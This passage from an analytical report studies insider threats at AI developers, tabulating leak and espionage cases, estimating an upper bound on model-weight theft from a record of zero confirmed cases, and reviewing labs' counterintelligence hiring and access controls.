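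| Laatsch, DIA | Espionage | Secret documents | Political values; very well established | No sign | Limited, since the FBI was the recipient |
| Source at The New York Times | Leak | Podcast drafts | Unknown | Colleagues shared doubts | Embarrassment |
| Source of the BBC memo | Leak | Memo to the board | Unknown | Unknown | Two leaders resigned |
| Source of the Maven emails, Google | Leak | Internal emails | Unknown | Possible | Embarrassment |
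| Source of the Dragonfly story, Google | Leak | Project documents | Objection to censorship; fairly well established | Possible | Exposed a secret plan |
| Four engineers, Google, 2019 | Alleged misuse | Documents and calendars | Disputed | Staff were organising | None known |
| Kathryn Spiers, Google, 2019 | Alleged unauthorised change | Browser notifications | Workers' rights; probable | Staff were organising | None known |
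| Source of the Azure documents, Microsoft | Leak | Customer information | Conscience is plausible | Possible | Exposed customer data; helped end a probable breach of terms |
| Abouammo, Twitter | Misuse of user data | Private account details | Money; well established | None | Put critics in danger |
| Alzabarah, Twitter | Alleged misuse of user data | Private account details | Unknown | None | Put critics in danger |
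| Contractor, Twitter, 2017 | Shut down Trump's account | Support tools | Unknown; they called it a mistake | Unknown | 11 minutes offline |
| Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali, Google | Alleged theft | Trade secrets | Unknown | No sign | Unknown |

### The AI cases by motive

The table below counts the 17 people at AI developers in two ways. The first column includes all 17, on the assumption that every accusation is true, and lists each person under the most plausible motive, if there is one. The second leaves out the nine people whose alleged acts are disputed or unproven.

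| Main motive | Disputed cases included | Disputed cases left out |
|---|---|---|
| A cause | 4 | 1 |
| Money or career | 3 | 1 |
| Personal grievance | 1 | 0 |
| Unknown | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

Lemoine is the one person in both columns who acted for a cause. The other three, Korbak, Balesni and Aschenbrenner, worked at OpenAI and dispute its account. So the number of ideological insiders at AI developers depends mostly on whether OpenAI was right about these three.

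With disputed cases included, four of the 17 (24%) acted for a cause, which is close to the 25% of American spies whose main motive was divided loyalties. The similarity is probably a coincidence. If all nine unknown motives were ideological, the share would be 76%. With disputed cases left out, it could be from 13% to 88%. The total of 17 might also be too high, because the source of the Astra story could be someone already on the list.

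Alfozan's motive may yet become clearer. Prosecutors found messages in which a member of the Saudi royal family told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). He agreed, but said he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested, so he could have been motivated by loyalty, money or both. His lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't over. They planned to ask a judge on 3 December to revoke his release on a $1 million bond (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, 2026).

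### How much zero thefts can prove

No insider is publicly confirmed to have stolen model weights from OpenAI or Anthropic, for a cause or any other reason. To infer anything about the true rate from this, we need to know how many person-years employees have worked at the two companies.

Public headcounts are patchy. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that during 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. Anthropic had roughly 5,000 by June 2026, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, and LinkedIn listed 10,473 people at OpenAI that July. The table shows two ways to estimate the headcounts between those dates. It covers January 2023 to November 2026 and assumes no growth after the last headcount.

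| | Person-years if staff grew by a steady percentage | Person-years if staff grew by a steady number |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6,700 | 9,100 |
| OpenAI | 13,600 | 18,600 |
| Both | 20,300 | 27,700 |

The midpoint is about 24,000 person-years. If thefts happen independently at a rate *r* per person-year, the chance of seeing none in *N* person-years is e^(−*rN*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, which happens when *rN* is about 3:

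upper bound = 3 ÷ 24,000 = 0.000125, or 125 per million person-years.

At a lab with 10,000 staff, that would mean five thefts every four years. The two growth assumptions give bounds of about 150 and 110. Including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would reduce the bound, but there are no good headcounts for their AI staff. Even 40,000 person-years would reduce it only to 75.

Known spies motivated mainly by divided loyalties appeared in the cleared American workforce at a rate of about 0.17 per million person-years. The upper bound for the labs is more than 700 times as high. The next table shows how likely a record of zero thefts would be if the labs' true rate matched the cleared workforce's or was much higher.

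| True rate at the labs | Per million person-years | Expected thefts so far | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the cleared workforce | 0.17 | 0.004 | 99.6% |
| 10 times as high | 1.7 | 0.04 | 96% |
| 100 times as high | 17 | 0.4 | 66% |
| About 700 times as high | 125 | 3 | 5% |

Even if lab staff were 100 times riskier than cleared staff, we would expect to have seen no thefts by now. To rule out a rate ten times that of cleared staff, the two companies would need about 1.8 million person-years without a theft, which would take more than a century at their current size.

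One confirmed ideological theft would raise the best estimate from zero to about 42 per million person-years and the upper bound from 125 to about 200. It would also establish a lower bound for the first time, at about 2 per million. That lower bound would be 12 times the rate for the cleared workforce, so a single case would be fairly strong evidence that lab staff steal for a cause more often than the average cleared person. But it wouldn't show that belief was the reason for the higher rate, since many cleared people have access to nothing as valuable as a frontier model.

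### Thefts that nobody has found

All these figures assume that a theft would have become public by now. That assumption would have been wrong for Los Alamos in 1949, when none of its four known spies had been publicly exposed. The same formula, applied to 6,000 person-years at the laboratory, would have given an upper bound of 500 per million, but the four spies make the actual rate about 670. If only one theft in four at today's labs becomes public within a few years, their upper bound is also 500.

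The number of person-years may also be misleading, because most employees can't copy the weights. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sella Nevo argued that no lab's chief executive could be 98% confident that each of 50 employees wouldn't steal the weights, given that someone might bribe them, extort them or appeal to their ideology. Even at 98% each, the chance that none of the 50 would steal them is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of a leak.

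This is compatible with a record of zero thefts. If 50 people at each company had full access to the weights throughout the period, the record would cover about 390 person-years, and the upper bound would be 3 ÷ 390, or about 0.8% per person per year. Nevo's 2% chance of betrayal, spread over five years, would be 0.4% per year. That is below the bound, so the record is too short to show whether he is too pessimistic.

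Leaks are more common than thefts of weights, but there is no good leak rate from other workplaces for comparison. If OpenAI is right about Korbak, Balesni and Aschenbrenner, the two companies had at least three ideological leaks in 24,000 person-years, or at least 125 per million person-years.

### Which cases become public

Labs publish little about their insiders, and better reporting rules might not change that. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers count the people at each level of access, the security violations and the employees whom security staff flag. These numbers are needed to calculate a proper rate, but the guide recommends giving them to regulators in confidence because published details could help a malicious insider.

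Thefts for money are more likely to reach court than leaks. When prosecutors charged Ding, the Department of Justice credited a strike force that protects advanced technology from foreign rivals. No similar body pursues people who tell reporters about an unreleased model. Four of the 17 people at AI developers (Ding, Alfozan, Li and the ByteDance intern) have faced criminal charges or a lawsuit from their employer, and none of the four has an established ideological motive.

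Courts also produce the best evidence of motive. CBS News found in the charging documents that a Beijing company had offered Ding more than $14,000 a month. Leak inquiries rarely uncover anything as specific, and many never identify the source. Leakers with a cause may want publicity for their material, but they usually want to stay anonymous, so their leaks add to the cases with an unknown motive. Suppose a lab has ten thefts for money and ten leaks for a cause, and investigators identify six of the thieves and two of the leakers. Of the identified insiders, 25% would have acted for a cause, although the true share is 50%.

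Employers can inflate the count by treating dissent as misconduct. Google's dismissals in 2019 and OpenAI's in 2026 may be examples. A company might also blame an unnamed employee for something management approved, and nobody has ruled this out for Grok. The biases don't cancel out predictably, so there is no sensible way to correct the count for them.

### Conditions that recur

If strong belief leads to insider acts by making people feel betrayed, people who acted for a cause should differ from people who acted for money. The table compares the clearest examples of each.

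| | Felt that the employer or country had broken a promise | Objected internally first | Sympathetic recipient | Access beyond their own work | Harsh response from management beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs, Hall and Seborer (cause) | Not clearly | No sign | Yes | Yes for Fuchs and Hall | No sign |
| Snowden (cause) | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | A reprimand, according to a House committee |
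| Laatsch (cause) | Yes | No sign | He thought so | Unclear | No sign |
| Dragonfly source (cause) | Unknown | Unknown | Probably | Unclear; few people knew | No sign |
| Lemoine (cause) | No | Yes | Partly | No; he was testing the chatbot | Executives rejected his case |
| Ding (money) | No sign | No sign | No, investors | Unclear | No sign |
| Abouammo (money) | No sign | No sign | No, he was paid | Yes | No sign |

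A sympathetic recipient is the most common condition among people who acted for a cause. This is less informative than it seems, because nobody can leak without a recipient. But they mostly chose someone they thought would use the material for the cause, while Ding and Abouammo dealt with people who could pay them. This pattern fits the prediction well that insiders act in line with their beliefs.

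A sense of betrayal explains the actions of Snowden and Laatsch better than those of the others. Hall was worried about what the US might do with the bomb, and Lemoine about the welfare of a chatbot, but neither man's main complaint was that his employer had dropped a commitment. The theory also predicts that Laatsch would have complained before he contacted a foreign government, and he doesn't appear to have done so.

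The evidence on internal channels is even less consistent. Google's executives listened to Lemoine and rejected his argument, and he then took it outside the company. But the New York Times and Dragonfly leaks both came after staff objections had at least partly worked, so listening to staff doesn't always prevent leaks. These cases can't show how often internal channels do prevent them, because when a channel persuades someone not to leak, there is no case to study.

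Shaw and Sellers' emphasis on trouble at work fits the reports about the ByteDance intern and possibly Snowden. It fits the thefts for money poorly, because Ding had an attractive job offer and Li had just received $7 million. There is no confirmed case at an AI lab in which colleagues who shared a belief encouraged an insider act or helped to hide one. At Los Alamos, the go-betweens were mostly friends and relatives from outside the laboratory.

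Harsh treatment by management is easier to find after an alleged act than before it. OpenAI's dismissals in October show how suspicion of one employee could affect others. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) reports that staff found the recorder on about 30 September, the day before OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers. OpenAI had already been questioning the researchers for weeks, so the discovery can't have started the inquiry, but it may have made OpenAI's response harsher.

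### How labs guard against insiders now

Ma (2026) reported in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* that Anthropic hired 33 people to look for spies between January and mid-November 2026, after hiring 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22 in the same period, after hiring nine in 2025. If they all stayed, Anthropic has about one for every 90 employees and OpenAI has about one for every 340, not counting anyone OpenAI hired before 2025.

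*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for "internal risk" roles watching its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. The company has also put turnstiles and tented areas in its offices, and Meta keeps its most advanced AI lab in a building that other staff can't enter.

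These measures seem aimed mainly at foreign governments. Before its shares began trading, Anthropic warned investors about applicants using false identities and about hostile states or competitors pressuring its staff. A lab would face these risks of infiltration and coercion even if none of its employees cared about AI policy.

Insider-risk investigators mostly monitor behaviour in their daily work. OpenAI's advertisement for a senior investigator asks for eight years' experience and a US security clearance, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article on the hiring. The investigator will search access records and computer logs, interview people, and use software that detects when sensitive data leaves the company or an employee suddenly acts out of character. Such software can flag an unusual download without identifying whether the person wants to sell the files or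 publish them. Security officers also recommend checking applicants' finances and social contacts, and using lie detectors. Like government vetting, those checks would probably miss beliefs that form later.

The labs' defences still have large gaps. The third of RAND's five security levels for model weights is meant to stop criminal gangs and ordinary insiders. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reported that assessments put both companies at or below that level. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But in its August risk report, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders as "out of scope" for its current safeguards and added that no frontier developer could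 stop them.

DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers called for tighter limits on what employees can access after the recorder was found at OpenAI. Nevo's example shows how much such limits could achieve. In it, each person with access has a 2% chance of being willing to steal the weights, independently of everyone else. A lab can give fewer people access, require two people to approve any copy, or both.

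| People with access | Chance that at least one is willing | Chance that at least two are willing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 10 | 18% | 1.6% |

If each person with access has a 2% chance of being a malicious insider and can act alone, cutting access from 50 people to ten reduces the risk from 64% to 18%. Also requiring two people to act together reduces it to at most 1.6%, since two malicious insiders would still have to find each other. The calculation is the same whether the 2% comes from greed, blackmail or conviction.

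Access controls do less to stop leaks of ideas, which researchers carry in their heads. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the Financial Times that labs would need to restrict employees' access to sensitive information, but Mehta notes that such measures could slow the development of new models.

The two-person rule is also weaker against colleagues who share a cause, because they have less reason than two would-be thieves to hide their intentions from each other.
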